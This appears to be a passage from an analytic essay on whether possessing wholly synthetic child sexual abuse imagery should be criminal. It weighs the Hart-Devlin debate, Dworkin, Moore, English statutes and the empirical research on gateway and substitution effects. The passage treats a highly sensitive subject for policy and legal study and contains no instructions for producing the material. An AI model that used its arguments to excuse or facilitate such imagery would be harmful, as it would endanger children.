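Devlin did not want to turn every vice into a crime. He thought lawmakers should allow as much freedom as is consistent with the integrity of society, and respect privacy where they can. They should be slow to act on new moral questions, because indignation may fade while the statute remains, and they should remember that the criminal law sets a minimum standard of conduct. He thought that adultery of the kind that breaks up marriages did as much damage as homosexuality, but he accepted that a law against it would be too hard to enforce. By 1965 he had written to *The Times* in support of the Wolfenden recommendations. This was consistent with his argument, which claimed only that Parliament was entitled to punish sex between men.

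Devlin proposed identifying a society's morals by asking what twelve randomly chosen jurors would agree on after discussion. Their judgement might rest largely on feeling, and it did not have to be right, so long as their belief was honest and dispassionate. He said a majority's dislike was not nearly enough, but deep and genuine disgust was a good sign that a practice had reached the limits of toleration. Almost any jury would condemn synthetic CSAM, so privacy is the only one of Devlin's principles that gives much reason not to punish someone for possessing it.

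### Is disgust a moral position?

Hart distinguished a society's positive morality, the morals its members actually share, from critical morality, the principles by which anyone can judge those morals. Whether the state may enforce positive morality is a question of critical morality, so nobody can settle it by showing that most people disapprove of something or that English law already punishes it. Whether a society has a right to preserve itself is also a question of critical morality. Hart suggested that if a society devoted itself mainly to persecuting a racial or religious minority, it might be better for it to disintegrate.

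He also argued that Devlin's treason analogy depended on a confusion about what a society is. Ronald Dworkin (1966) summarises the objection in *Wolność a moralizm*, the Polish translation of his essay "Liberty and Moralism". If "society" has its ordinary meaning, it is absurd to suppose that every practice people find deeply immoral endangers a society's existence. If the word means the particular moral beliefs people currently hold, any change in those beliefs ends the society by definition, but nobody has a right to prevent such changes by force.

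Devlin answered in a footnote that he had meant only that any departure from shared morality could endanger society, not that every departure did. In his view, lawmakers should therefore not rule out acting against any departure. Dworkin pointed out that this weaker claim proves little. Strong public disapproval at first only allows lawmakers to consider a ban, but by the end of the argument it is enough to justify one, although Devlin has offered no separate evidence of danger.

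Later events have not supported Devlin's fear. Parliament legalised most private sex between men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967. When Scotland considered repealing Section 28, a law against promoting homosexuality, one community worker warned that repeal "could destroy Scottish society". *Social Integrity and Private ‘Immorality’* treats this remark as an echo of Devlin. The Scottish Parliament repealed the law in 2000, and Scottish society did not collapse. In *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Feinberg expected most modern readers to find Devlin's theory of disintegration impossible to defend.

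Devlin's essays also contain an argument that does not depend on social collapse. As The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis* explains, Hart treated it separately, as the "conservative thesis". In Dworkin's reconstruction, private conduct gradually changes the environment in which everyone must live and raise children. On this view, lawmakers must decide whether the institutions at risk, such as the family, are worth protecting, and whether the conduct that threatens them is wrong. Science cannot answer these questions, and lawmakers can no longer defer to a church, so in a democracy they should follow the community's moral convictions.

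Dworkin was prepared to grant a good deal of this. According to Guest (2014), in *Objectivity in Law and Morality*, he agreed that the community's morality should count, and objected to Devlin's "idea of what counts as the community's morality". In Dworkin's view, a person who condemns gay men has a moral position only if he has a reason, and some reasons don't qualify:

- He may be prejudiced, and look down on people for characteristics they cannot help.
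- He may say only that gay men make him sick. A moral position is supposed to justify such a reaction, so the reaction cannot justify the position.
- He may rely on a factual claim so implausible that he would never accept such poor evidence on another subject.
- He may merely be repeating what everybody else says.

Even if his reason passes these tests, he has to apply it consistently. If he cites the Bible against homosexuality but ignores it on sex outside marriage, and can't explain the difference, he doesn't really hold the principle he appeals to.

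Dworkin's test works well against laws based on disgust but less well against laws based on conviction. He allowed that a biblical prohibition could support a genuine moral position, so a community of strict and consistent believers would pass his test, and he would need some other objection to their laws. Opponents of synthetic CSAM must also do more than call it revolting to pass the test. The claim that it treats the abuse of children as entertainment is a reason, but anyone who gives it should be ready to explain whether it also applies to films about murder.

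In the mid-1960s most criminal-law theorists thought Hart had clearly won his debate with Devlin. Yet Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin’s The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, reports that when a journal marked the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book, well over half the contributors thought Devlin had the better case. Wall (2023), in *Introduction*, considers it obvious that the law should enforce some morality, since it forbids murder, rape and burglary. Wall asks only which parts of morality the law should enforce. A liberal can accept this and answer that it should enforce the parts that prevent harm. Legal moralists need an argument for going further, and the most developed one now draws little on Devlin.

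### Moore's argument from desert

The American legal philosopher Michael Moore is a retributivist, meaning he thinks it good in itself that wrongdoers receive the punishment they deserve, even if it benefits nobody else. Thaysen (2017) explains in *Infidelity and the Possibility of a Liberal Legal Moralism* that this view gives the state some reason to criminalise every moral wrong, and no reason to criminalise anything else. The reason is stronger the more wrong the act is and the more culpable the people who do it. It makes no difference whether the act weakens society.

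Moore then gives many reasons against punishment. Lawmakers should hold back if they have reasonable doubts about whether an act is wrong, or if they can't write a clear and general law against it. Every criminal law also restricts liberty, which people need to run their own lives, and enforcement is costly. Moore (2017), in *Liberty and the Constitution*, defends two moral rights against the state, neither of which he treats as absolute. One is a right not to be coerced for improper reasons, such as one's own good, and the other is a right not to be coerced without sufficient reason. So pushing into a supermarket queue may be wrong, but the wrong is too small to justify a prosecution.

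Moore expects the results to be "quite liberal-in-outcome". Thaysen identifies only three bans that he says his theory supports and liberalism does not: bans on cruelty to animals, mutilating dead bodies and causing the extinction of a species. Of these acts, mutilating a corpse is the closest to keeping a private image. A corpse feels nothing, and nobody is upset if nobody finds out, but most people would still call the act wrong. The comparison is imperfect because a corpse was once a particular person, whereas synthetic CSAM depicts no real person.

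Moore's theory avoids the main objections to Devlin. It requires an act to be wrong in fact, so public disgust, however strong, cannot make an innocent act punishable. But his theory protects private thought less than Mill's does. If a cruel fantasy is morally wrong, Moore has a reason to punish it and must rely on liberty to outweigh that reason, while Mill would see no reason to punish it.

Thaysen doubts that Moore's weighing of reasons for and against punishment gives results as liberal as Moore hopes. Infidelity usually breaks a promise. It can ruin a life built around a relationship, and it sometimes leaves the deceived partner with symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress. Thaysen argues that if adultery is a serious wrong, none of Moore's reasons against punishment is strong enough to keep it legal, so either Moore's theory needs revision or adultery should be a crime.

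Moore believes that sex in itself raises few moral questions, but an affair is wrong mostly because it is a betrayal. He would have a better reply if he argued that letting the police investigate marriages is costly and intrusive. That reply has some force, but it also counts against searching a man's computer for pictures he has never shown to anyone. The legal philosopher Antony Duff proposes instead that the law punish only public wrongs, those that are properly the business of citizens in general. An affair would then usually be a matter for the couple, but a legal moralist who took this line would have to explain why a picture that nobody else sees is a public matter.

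### From photographs to drawings in English law

English law first covered sexual images of real children and later extended to images of children who don't exist. The Protection of Children Act 1978 made it a crime to take, distribute or show an indecent photograph of a child, and Parliament criminalised possession in 1988. The Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 extended these offences to the **pseudo-photograph**, an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 then criminalised possession of **prohibited images** of children, which include drawings, cartoons and computer-generated pictures that don't look like photographs. The 2009 offence applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland has its own legislation.

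| Type of image | What the image must be like | Maximum prison sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph | Indecent, and of a person under 18 | 10 years for making or distributing; 5 for possession |
| Pseudo-photograph | Indecent, looks like a photograph, and gives the main impression of a person under 18 | 10 years for making or distributing; 5 for possession |
| Prohibited image | Pornographic; shows sexual content of a kind listed in the Act; "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character"; gives the main impression of a person under 18 | 3 years for possession |

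Parliament set the 10-year and 5-year maximums in 2000. It also provided defences, such as having a legitimate reason to possess the material. Realistic AI-generated images count as pseudo-photographs, so the possession charge that the American courts dismissed in *Anderegg* could have carried up to 5 years in England. English courts also treat deliberately downloading an image as "making" it, which exposes many people who possess such images to the 10-year maximum.

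The case for the 1994 change was mainly practical, and resembled the argument about the difficulty of prosecution that the US Supreme Court rejected in 2002. The argument is indirectly based on harm, and it does not apply to drawings, because nobody would mistake them for a record of real abuse.

The government relied on other arguments about harm to justify the 2009 offence. According to Gray (2015), in *Virtual victims?*, the government said in its consultation paper that abusers could use the images to groom children, and that the images could encourage real abuse by reinforcing sexual feelings towards children. It also noted that the police could not prosecute suspects who had only drawings or other non-photographic images. Gray supports the offence but accepts that there was no empirical evidence that such images lead to abuse.

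Some arguments for the offence do not depend on harm. Maria Eagle, then a justice minister, said when she announced the plan in 2008 that such images had no place in society. Gray adds that sexual depictions of children are unacceptable in British culture, and that free speech in the UK, unlike in the US, may yield to the protection of public morality. He also suggests that courts may interpret "obscene" by the test in the Obscene Publications Act 1959, whether material tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to see it. The law would then partly be protecting the owner from himself, which Moore considers an improper purpose.

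The wording of the offence fits these arguments better than it fits the arguments from harm. Prosecutors do not have to show that the owner had contact with children or was likely to abuse one, but they must satisfy a jury that the picture is grossly offensive, disgusting or obscene. Devlin would have approved of leaving that decision to a jury.

In defence of the law, Gray points out that carrying a weapon in public is also a crime, even for someone who would never use it. A ban can prevent harm overall without evidence of harm in each case. But weapons plainly contribute to assaults, and the government needed some reason to think that drawings contribute to abuse.

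Hart feared giving juries too much freedom to decide what is immoral. His example was *Shaw v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1961), in which the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the conviction of a man who had published a directory of prostitutes. One of the charges was "conspiracy to corrupt public morals", an offence that many lawyers thought had died out in the eighteenth century. Hart complained that almost anything two people did together was now criminal if a jury later found it immoral. The 2009 Act is much more precise because it lists the kinds of sexual content it covers, but two juries could still disagree about whether the same drawing is disgusting.

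### Why the same reasoning should not convict gay men

Lord Simonds, one of the judges in *Shaw*, imagined that Parliament might one day legalise sex between men, and thought the courts should still be able to punish people who publicly encouraged it. In 1959 Devlin could point to "a general abhorrence of homosexuality", and much of it was sincere. Anyone who wants to punish the possession of synthetic CSAM simply because it is immoral needs to explain why Simonds was wrong. Justice Antonin Scalia raised the opposite challenge when the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on gay sex in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), protesting that the decision meant the end of all laws based on morals.

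One reply is that the men consented. The European Court of Human Rights relied on this in *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), when it ruled against Northern Ireland's ban. It held that other people's shock or offence could not on its own justify punishing consenting adults for what they did in private. Consent separates gay sex from child abuse, because children cannot consent. It is less useful for judging a man alone with a picture of no real person, because no one else is involved who could give or withhold consent. A legal moralist might say that the picture shows something to which no child could consent. But the man has not wronged a fictional child, just as the owner of a film has not wronged a character who is murdered in it.

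Another reply is based on equal status. The old laws treated gay men as inferior and required them to give up sex with any willing partner they might want, which heterosexuals did not have to do. A ban on synthetic CSAM does not deny people a relationship they have a claim to. This reply works better than the one based on consent because it points to an injustice in the old laws that is largely absent from the ban.

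It also limits what the new law may do. Many people who are sexually attracted to children did not choose to be, and Dworkin's objection to condemning people for what they cannot help applies to them too. The state may punish what they do, but it should not use a possession charge to punish the attraction itself. Equality explains why the two bans differ, but it is not by itself a reason to ban the images. *Social Integrity and Private ‘Immorality’* argues that one can defend some private "immorality" without believing in a morally private sphere. If so, we can condemn the old laws without protecting everything people do at home.

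Moore's reply is the most direct. He holds that sex between men is not wrong, so the state never had a reason to punish it and the majority was mistaken. This answer is logically complete. If keeping synthetic CSAM is wrong, a theory that punishes only real wrongs can consistently treat the two cases differently.

But many lawmakers in 1959 also believed they were punishing a real wrong. Moore would tell them to hold back if they had reasonable doubts, but that would not have stopped those who had none. Dworkin's questions might have helped more, because a lawmaker who could offer only disgust or far-fetched claims about the effects of homosexuality would have had to notice how weak his reasons were. He could also have listened to people who disagreed, since Devlin himself acknowledged that some people sincerely believed homosexuality was neither immoral nor unnatural.

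Hardly anyone says the same about synthetic CSAM, and most people who oppose punishing its private possession still condemn it. Agreement was Devlin's test, but it is not enough to satisfy Moore's. A legal moralist who accepts that a particular image harms nobody must still explain why keeping it is wrong, and why the wrong is serious enough to justify searching someone's home and sending them to prison.

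## Does synthetic abuse imagery harm real children?

Most people who want to ban synthetic CSAM argue that it endangers real children, including children its owner will never meet. If they are right, possessing it isn't harmless wrongdoing, and defending a ban doesn't require legal moralism.

Synthetic abuse imagery could harm real children in several ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. Hardly anyone doubts that a faked sexual picture of a real schoolgirl harms her. It is far less clear how any child is affected when a man looks at an image that depicts no real person.

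### Seven kinds of harm

Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) set out the child-protection position in detail in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Ó Ciardha is a researcher at the University of Kent, Buckley used to head child safety at Google, and Portnoff works for Thorn, a non-profit that provides child-safety services to technology companies. They think people underestimate the harm of AI-generated material because of two mistakes. People look for a victim in the picture and miss the harm it does elsewhere, and because they judge it less bad than physical abuse, they treat it as though it weren't bad at all.

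The paper lists seven kinds of harm. Some of them depend on a real child's likeness, and others could occur without one:

| Harm | How it could hurt a child | Would it remain if the image showed no real child? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depicting real children | A sexual image with her likeness humiliates and distresses her | No |
| Coercion, grooming and extortion | An offender blackmails her with a faked picture, or uses images to make abuse seem ordinary | Blackmail with her picture would not; grooming would, if he showed her the images |
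| Normalisation | Users come to think of abuse as acceptable | Yes, if viewing has this effect |
| Gateway to offending | Users move on to images of real abuse, or to abuse itself | Yes, if viewing has this effect |
| Exploitation by peers | Teenagers make sexual images of their classmates | No |
| Impaired detection | Investigators lose time on children who don't exist | Yes, if the images look real and reach investigators |
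| Profit | A trade in synthetic images feeds demand for real ones | Yes, if the trade has this effect |

Ó Ciardha and colleagues would object to the last column. They use "AI CSAM" for both altered pictures of real children and wholly synthetic images, and they argue that both contribute to a "broader ecosystem of harm". Grouping them is sensible when briefing police, who have to deal with both, but a law against possessing images that depict no real child needs evidence about those images specifically.

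#### Harms that need a real child

The evidence of harm is strongest for pictures of identifiable children. In the UK, under-18s can use a service called Report Remove to get sexual images of themselves taken down. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) reports that by early October, 420 children had reported apparently faked or altered images of themselves to the service, compared with 397 in all of 2025. In one of the surveys that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, one in ten minors knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for new approaches to AI safety, cites an Australian survey in which 41% of young victims of sexual extortion said the blackmailer had digitally manipulated the material.

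These harms easily justify action against deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered pictures of real people) and against nudification tools, which turn ordinary pictures into sexual ones. They don't apply to images like those in the *Anderegg* charges, where the government conceded that nobody could link the images to an actual child. Prosecutors may find it hard to concede this in other cases. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery and gets websites to remove it, has reported AI-generated images with the likenesses of known abuse victims. Someone who finds such an image might honestly think that it shows no one. So even though the law can clearly define images that depict no real child, an owner or a police officer can't always check whether a particular image is one of them.

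Synthetic imagery can also involve real children through its training data. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to CSAM in LAION-5B, a public dataset of about five billion captioned images. Its publisher released a cleaned version the next year, but developers had already trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on the original. A survivor can reasonably object to anyone using a picture of her abuse to build a product, even if nothing the product makes looks like her.

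Like PACT's argument about training data, this objection is stronger against developers than against someone who merely keeps the output, and it doesn't apply to a system trained without abuse images. A law based only on this harm would therefore have to treat images differently depending on which system produced them, and investigators often couldn't tell.

#### Harms that would remain

Impaired detection is the best supported of the other harms, because it requires no theory about how viewing the images affects people. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that platforms don't consistently label AI-generated images when they report them, so investigators may learn only after much work that there is no child to find. They cite several organisations that describe the strain on investigators, but they give no figure for the hours lost. The harm also comes mainly from images that circulate, since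 a file that stays on one computer takes up investigators' time only if the police search that computer.

The claim about profit is less certain. The IWF has documented people selling synthetic images and taking custom orders, so there is a market for them, but this doesn't prove that buyers then want more images of real abuse. They might want fewer, as the US Supreme Court supposed in 2002. The effect probably differs between someone who collects everything he can find and someone who chose synthetic images because he didn't want a child to suffer.

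Normalisation and the gateway to offending matter most for private possession, because they could occur without the owner showing the image to anyone. Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain them using a model by the psychologist Michael Seto, which separates what motivates an offender, such as sexual interest in children, from what makes it easier for him to act, such as poor self-control, alcohol or an unsupervised child. A man may have the motive but avoid CSAM out of conscience or fear of prison. He may see synthetic images as a safe exception, particularly if he thinks they are legal. (In a 2024 UK survey, 40% of adults thought they were or weren't sure.) He then gets used to the images, meets people online who tell him that his interest is normal, and loses some of his inhibitions.

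Each step is plausible, but the paper mostly says that AI-generated material "may" or "risks" having these effects. It also acknowledges that evidence directly linking offenders' harm-minimising beliefs to their risk of offending is "scant". The IWF found forum users who talked about sharing AI-generated images as a deliberate "gateway" to CSAM of real children. Those discussions are good evidence of what the users intend, but they don't show whether sharing the images actually leads people to CSAM of real children.

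The opposite effect is about as plausible. The same man might use synthetic images instead of looking for real ones or approaching a child. Philosophers such as Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri raised this possibility before today's image generators existed. Both effects could also occur, in different men, in which case even a ban that left the total amount of abuse unchanged would change which children suffered it.

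### What the counts can show

From January to June 2026, IWF analysts found 6,310 abuse images of children that had been made with AI, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). That is 40% more in half the time, so the monthly rate nearly tripled. In *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026), the charity used the increase to press for legislation. The figures cover only still images that met the UK's legal definition of CSAM. They exclude video, which the charity says is also increasing.

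The counts show that many illegal AI-generated images are on the internet and that analysts are finding more of them. But the totals depend on where the analysts look. In one month of 2023, they found more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated images on a single forum on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. Of the images they assessed, they judged 27% to be illegal. Searching one more forum could therefore add thousands of images to a year's total. The counts also exclude images that people make and keep to themselves, which are the ones a ban on home possession is meant to cover.

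Counts of reports are even harder to interpret. *Position* cites more than 440,000 AI-related reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that most of the AI-related reports in 2025 came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in data gathered to train AI models. Many of those reports may therefore concern older pictures of real children rather than AI-generated material.

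Counting images cannot show whether they lead to abuse. If recorded abuse rose along with the number of images, both might be rising because the police were looking harder. If recorded abuse fell while the number of images rose, the images might have replaced some abuse, or something unrelated might have reduced it.

### People caught with abuse images

Research on AI-generated material has barely begun, so both sides rely on older studies of people who viewed CSAM, most of which presumably showed real children. *Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis to estimate how many online offenders had already committed a "contact" offence, meaning a sexual offence involving physical contact with a victim, and how many did so later. *A meta-analysis of recidivism rates among individuals who commit child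 sexual exploitation* (Baskurt, Babchishin and colleagues, 2025) updated the work on later offences with about ten times as many people.

The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines for federal sentences, examined court files for two reports to find out what else people convicted of CSAM offences had done. *Prior Criminal Sexually Dangerous Behavior*, a chapter of the 2012 report, reviews the research as well as the Commission's own cases. *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021) repeats the analysis with newer cases. Both sets of figures cover people sentenced under the guideline for possessing, receiving or distributing the material, not the one for producing it.

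| Source | Earlier or simultaneous offences | Later offences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seto and colleagues, 2011 | Contact offences: 12% in official records (4,464 people), 55% by their own account (523 people) | 2.0% committed a contact offence within 1.5 to 6 years |
| U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2012 | Any other sexual offence, including allegations: 35% of 1,654 people | About 7% of an earlier group committed a sexual offence |
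| U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2021 | Any other sexual offence, including allegations: 48% of 1,340 people | Police rearrested 4.3% of 1,093 people for a sex offence within three years |
| Baskurt and colleagues, 2025 | Not studied | 1.5% committed a contact offence within about five years |

People who think that viewing leads to abuse usually quote the middle column, and their opponents quote the last one. The two columns measure different things, and neither shows whether viewing causes abuse.

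One study pushed the pooled figure up to 55%. Researchers at the federal prison in Butner, North Carolina, studied 155 men in a treatment programme, using lie-detector tests to encourage honesty. Official records showed that 26% of the men had committed a contact offence, but 85% admitted one in therapy. Critics object that men in such a programme are not typical. Without this study, the pooled figure falls to about 42%, which is still far higher than the rate in official records and means that many men who collect abuse images have also sexually abused a child.

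The Commission's figures cover much more than contact offences. They include asking a child for sexual pictures online, previous convictions for CSAM and, in the 2021 report, sexual chats with undercover officers posing as children. The Commission didn't require a conviction. According to its presentation of the 2012 results, 520 of the 1,654 cases involved a conviction or a finding in the pre-sentence report, and allegations brought the total to 581. Baskurt and colleagues note that the police have more cases than they can investigate and may give priority to higher-risk suspects, so the figure could have risen to 48% without viewers becoming more dangerous.

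All of these earlier offences could have come before the viewing. A man who already abuses children is likely to want such images, so abuse may lead to viewing instead of the reverse. Baskurt and colleagues found only one set of data, from Ontario, that recorded which kind of offence came first. *Temporal Order of Sexual Offending Is Risk-Relevant* reports that, among men who had committed both kinds, those whose image offence came first posed a greater risk of reoffending. That fits the gateway theory a little better than its rival. But the first offence in a criminal record is the first one the police discovered, which may have happened years after the man's actual first offence.

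The figures for later offences are reassuring, particularly for people with no known history of abuse. Baskurt and colleagues found that 0.6% of those whose only sexual offences involved images went on to commit a known contact offence, compared with 8.8% of those who had committed a contact offence before. Endrass, Urbaniok and colleagues had found much the same in *The consumption of Internet child pornography and violent and sex offending* (2009), which studied 231 men caught in a Swiss police operation. Only two had a previous conviction for a hands-on sex offence, and only two committed one in the next six years. The researchers concluded that consuming such images is not in itself a risk factor for abuse.

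That conclusion goes further than the data. The Swiss researchers had no comparison group of similar men who hadn't looked at the images, so they couldn't tell whether looking had raised a low risk or left it unchanged. Their subjects had also just been prosecuted, which probably deterred some of them from further offences. And official records miss most abuse. The Commission cites an estimate that only about 1 in 20 cases of child sexual abuse comes to light.

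Across four studies, 38% of people confidentially admitted to new image offences, about nine times the rate in official records, so the records are a poor guide to viewing. Only two of those studies asked about new contact offences. In one, 3.8% of people admitted to such an offence after about two and a half years, and in the other nobody did. If viewing usually led to abuse within a few years, these figures should be higher. But two small studies of people in treatment can't rule out a moderate effect.

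If viewing causes abuse, people who view more should also commit more abuse, other things being equal, but the evidence on this conflicts. A *Summary of Some Useful Aspects of USSC's 2012 Report*, which federal defence lawyers compiled, highlights the Commission's finding that the number of images a person had was generally not associated with a much higher rate of other sexual offences. This would be stronger evidence against the gateway theory if the number of images had varied more among defendants. In 2019, more than three quarters of them had at least 600 images, so there may have been too few people with small collections to compare them with.

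Even if images cause no abuse, the 42% figure might still be a reason for a ban, because possession could lead the police to men who are abusing children. The Commission mentions critics who think it unfair to punish one person for what others like him have done. A narrower version of the argument avoids this objection by treating possession as a reason to investigate, not as a reason for a long sentence. Whether it works for synthetic images depends on how many people who have *only* synthetic images also abuse children, which we can't learn from these studies.

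### People who search for the material

Police files cover only people who were caught, so Protect Children, a Finnish charity, tried to reach others by placing an anonymous survey where people searching for CSAM on the dark web would find it. In 2022, Tegan Insoll and colleagues published an analysis of about 1,500 responses. Of the respondents, 42% said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing CSAM, and 58% said they were afraid that viewing it might lead them to commit sexual acts. Those who viewed more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to have sought contact.

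Ó Ciardha and colleagues use this survey as evidence of escalation, and it's probably their best evidence. It reached people the police had never identified, and respondents had little to gain by confessing. Many of them evidently believe that the gateway theory applies to them.

Nobody can say how typical the respondents are, because the data include only people who chose to answer. Someone distressed by his own behaviour may be more willing to answer a survey from a child-protection charity than someone who is content with it. Respondents may also have lied or exaggerated, and the researchers had no way to check. The gateway theory predicts the link between heavy viewing and seeking contact, but a strong sexual interest in children would produce it too, by causing both. Seeking contact "after viewing CSAM" also doesn't mean seeking it because of the viewing, since anything a weekly viewer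 does comes after viewing.

### The Czech evidence for substitution

The best-known evidence that images replace abuse comes from the Czech Republic, where the communist government banned all pornography until it fell in 1989. Pornography then became widely available. Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss (2011) compared police records from about 15 years before this sudden change in the law with records from the 18 years after it. Possessing CSAM was not a crime at any point in the period they studied, which ended in 2007.

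Reported child sexual abuse fell markedly after 1989, rose again to peaks in 1995 and 1998, then resumed its fall. Reported rape did not increase over the period as a whole, although robbery and other non-sexual crimes rose sharply. The researchers concluded that some potential offenders probably used pornography, including CSAM, as a substitute for committing sex crimes. They did not approve of using real children to make it, but suggested that artificial material might be used instead. Studies of Denmark and Japan had found similar patterns.

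The robbery figures make it less likely that the police just stopped recording crime. But much else also changed in 1989, including the police, the courts, family life and people's willingness to report abuse. Reported child abuse had already been falling since the early 1970s, when pornography was illegal. The researchers measured availability mainly through a publisher's magazine sales and household internet access, neither of which shows how many people were looking at CSAM. And because the whole country got access to every kind of pornography at once, the study can't separate the effect of CSAM from that of adult pornography.

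National totals also don't show how individuals change, so abuse could fall overall while some men became more dangerous because of what they watched. Ó Ciardha and colleagues make a related criticism that studies of these totals depend on natural changes instead of controlled ones. This is fair, but it applies equally to the studies of offenders they rely on.

The Commission's 2012 review concluded that most research suggested viewing CSAM did not cause people to commit other sexual offences in the absence of other risk factors. It also reported research showing that viewing did not make such offences less likely. These findings count against the strong version of each theory. Most people caught with images don't go on to a detected contact offence within five years, and there is hardly any evidence from individuals, as opposed to countries, that images keep would-be abusers away from children.

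### Why the question is still open

*Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism* (D'Urso and Giuliani, 2026) reviewed 29 studies of online and contact offenders. Most of the evidence on how people come to offend came from surveying people once or looking back at their pasts, so it couldn't establish what led to what, and more studies of the same kind won't help much.

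Researchers usually test whether something causes harm by randomly assigning people to use it or go without it. No ethics board would approve such a trial with abuse images, and in most countries running one would be a crime. Without random assignment, people who view the images will differ from people who don't, above all in their sexual interest in children. SMART Office's *Internet-Facilitated Sexual Offending*, a US Justice Department review, notes that the link between CSAM and paedophilia is strong enough for psychiatrists to treat CSAM use as relevant evidence when diagnosing it. It is therefore very hard to rule out that sexual interest in children explains both the viewing and any abuse by the people who view the images.

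Small effects are also hard to detect when the outcome is rare. Suppose that viewing synthetic images doubled a man's chance of committing a detected contact offence within five years, from 0.6% to 1.2%. Researchers would have to follow about 3,900 viewers and 3,900 otherwise similar non-viewers to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. An effect of that size could be too small for any existing study to detect, yet among 100,000 viewers it would mean 600 more men caught abusing children, and presumably others who were never caught.

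Finally, synthetic images may have different effects from photographs of real abuse. They could be less dangerous, because a user who avoids real images for moral reasons may have other scruples too. But users can also tailor synthetic images to their own tastes, which Ó Ciardha and colleagues expect to speed up escalation, so the images could instead be more dangerous. We can't tell which is true from the older studies, since most of the samples that Baskurt and colleagues pooled date from 2000 to 2010.

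### What evidence would settle it

The most useful study would follow people with a sexual interest in children who are not known to the police. Germany's Dunkelfeld project already offers such people confidential treatment. Researchers could regularly ask them what they view and do, and compare those who use only synthetic images with those who use real ones and those who use neither. If people who used only synthetic images went on to real images or abuse more often than non-users with similar levels of sexual interest and self-control, that would strongly support the gateway theory. If they did so less often, it would strongly support the substitution theory. Researchers would need to check the result in other groups, because people who seek help are unusual.

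Investigators could get better information about timing from seized computers. Files and search histories are often dated, so investigators could record whether synthetic images came before or after real ones in many cases. This could refute the gateway theory for many offenders by showing that they started with real images, though it wouldn't reveal what would have happened without the synthetic ones.

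If countries or states tightened their laws at different times, researchers could also compare trends in abuse before and after each change. They would need repeated surveys asking young people about abuse, since police records also change when police priorities do. They would also have to show that a ban had reduced viewing, because a ban that nobody obeyed would appear to have no effect on abuse whichever theory was true.

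Other questions are much easier to answer. For example, police forces could find out within a year how seriously synthetic images impair the detection of real abuse by logging the hours they spend on images that turn out to be synthetic.

### Acting before the answer

A regulator can't wait ten years for a cohort study, but many useful measures don't depend on the result. Faked images of real children, extortion and sending sexual images to a child all do harm, whether or not viewing synthetic imagery leads people to abuse children. A regulator could also require platforms to state in every report whether they believe an image is AI-generated, how confident they are and why. Investigators should not treat the label as proof, because a mistake could leave a real child without help.

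The present evidence doesn't show that private viewing of wholly synthetic images is safe, or that it leads to abuse, so the conclusion depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Ó Ciardha and colleagues hold that calling such material harmless is an extraordinary claim and "demands extraordinary evidence". American courts put the burden on the government, and found in *Anderegg* that the government had not met it.

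Children can't consent to carrying the risk, so precaution is a good reason not to distribute synthetic images as a public-health measure on the strength of the Czech figures. Even Ó Ciardha and colleagues accept that some strictly controlled material, distinct from AI CSAM, might one day help certain people to avoid offending, but nobody has tested it. Precaution gives less guidance on whether to imprison people for possession, because if the substitution theory is true of enough men, deterring them from synthetic images could lead some of them to abuse children.

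A regulator should therefore demand stronger evidence for harsher measures. Stopping a company from selling such images does the public almost no harm, so a plausible risk is enough to justify it. Imprisoning someone for a private file takes away their liberty and requires the police to search homes, so it needs better evidence than anyone has yet produced. Where possession is already a crime, as in England, the same uncertainty is a reason to concentrate on the suspects most likely to be abusing children. Baskurt and colleagues recommend this for CSAM cases in general, and would reserve long sentences and intensive supervision for people whom a validated risk assessment identifies as dangerous.

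Any new ban should include funding for an evaluation and a date by which legislators must review the results. Surveys of viewing and abuse need to start before the ban, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards how common they were.

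## Can a private image be wrong if it harms no one?

Researchers may need many years to find out whether looking at synthetic CSAM in private makes people more likely to abuse children. Meanwhile, philosophers can ask whether it would be wrong even if it had no such effect. Suppose a man keeps an image that nobody else ever sees. It doesn't affect how he treats anyone, the software that made it was not trained on pictures of real abuse, and the file disappears when he dies. If keeping the image would still be wrong, its opponents need not wait for the evidence on harm, and legal moralists have the wrong their theory requires. Otherwise, the moral case against such images depends on the harm they do or might do.

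The answer also depends on whether the image shows a real adult, a real child or, as with synthetic CSAM, no real person. An argument that works for a deepfake of an actress may not work when the person shown doesn't exist.

### Two dilemmas about acts without victims

Luck (2009), in *The gamer’s dilemma*, started from video games. Players kill computer-controlled characters all the time, and if anyone objects, they answer that nobody got hurt. Luck pointed out that the same answer would excuse a game in which the player abuses a virtual child, which most players would find appalling. Rami Ali, in *The video gamer’s dilemmas* (2022), sets the problem out as three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true:

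1. Virtual murder in a video game is morally permissible.
2. Virtual child abuse in a video game is not.
3. The two do not differ in any way that matters morally.

Ali explains in *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma* (2015) why the usual defence of virtual murder also covers virtual child abuse. The characters a player kills cannot be wronged, and neither can virtual children. A consistent person therefore has to give up either the claim that virtual murder is permissible or the claim that virtual child abuse is wrong.

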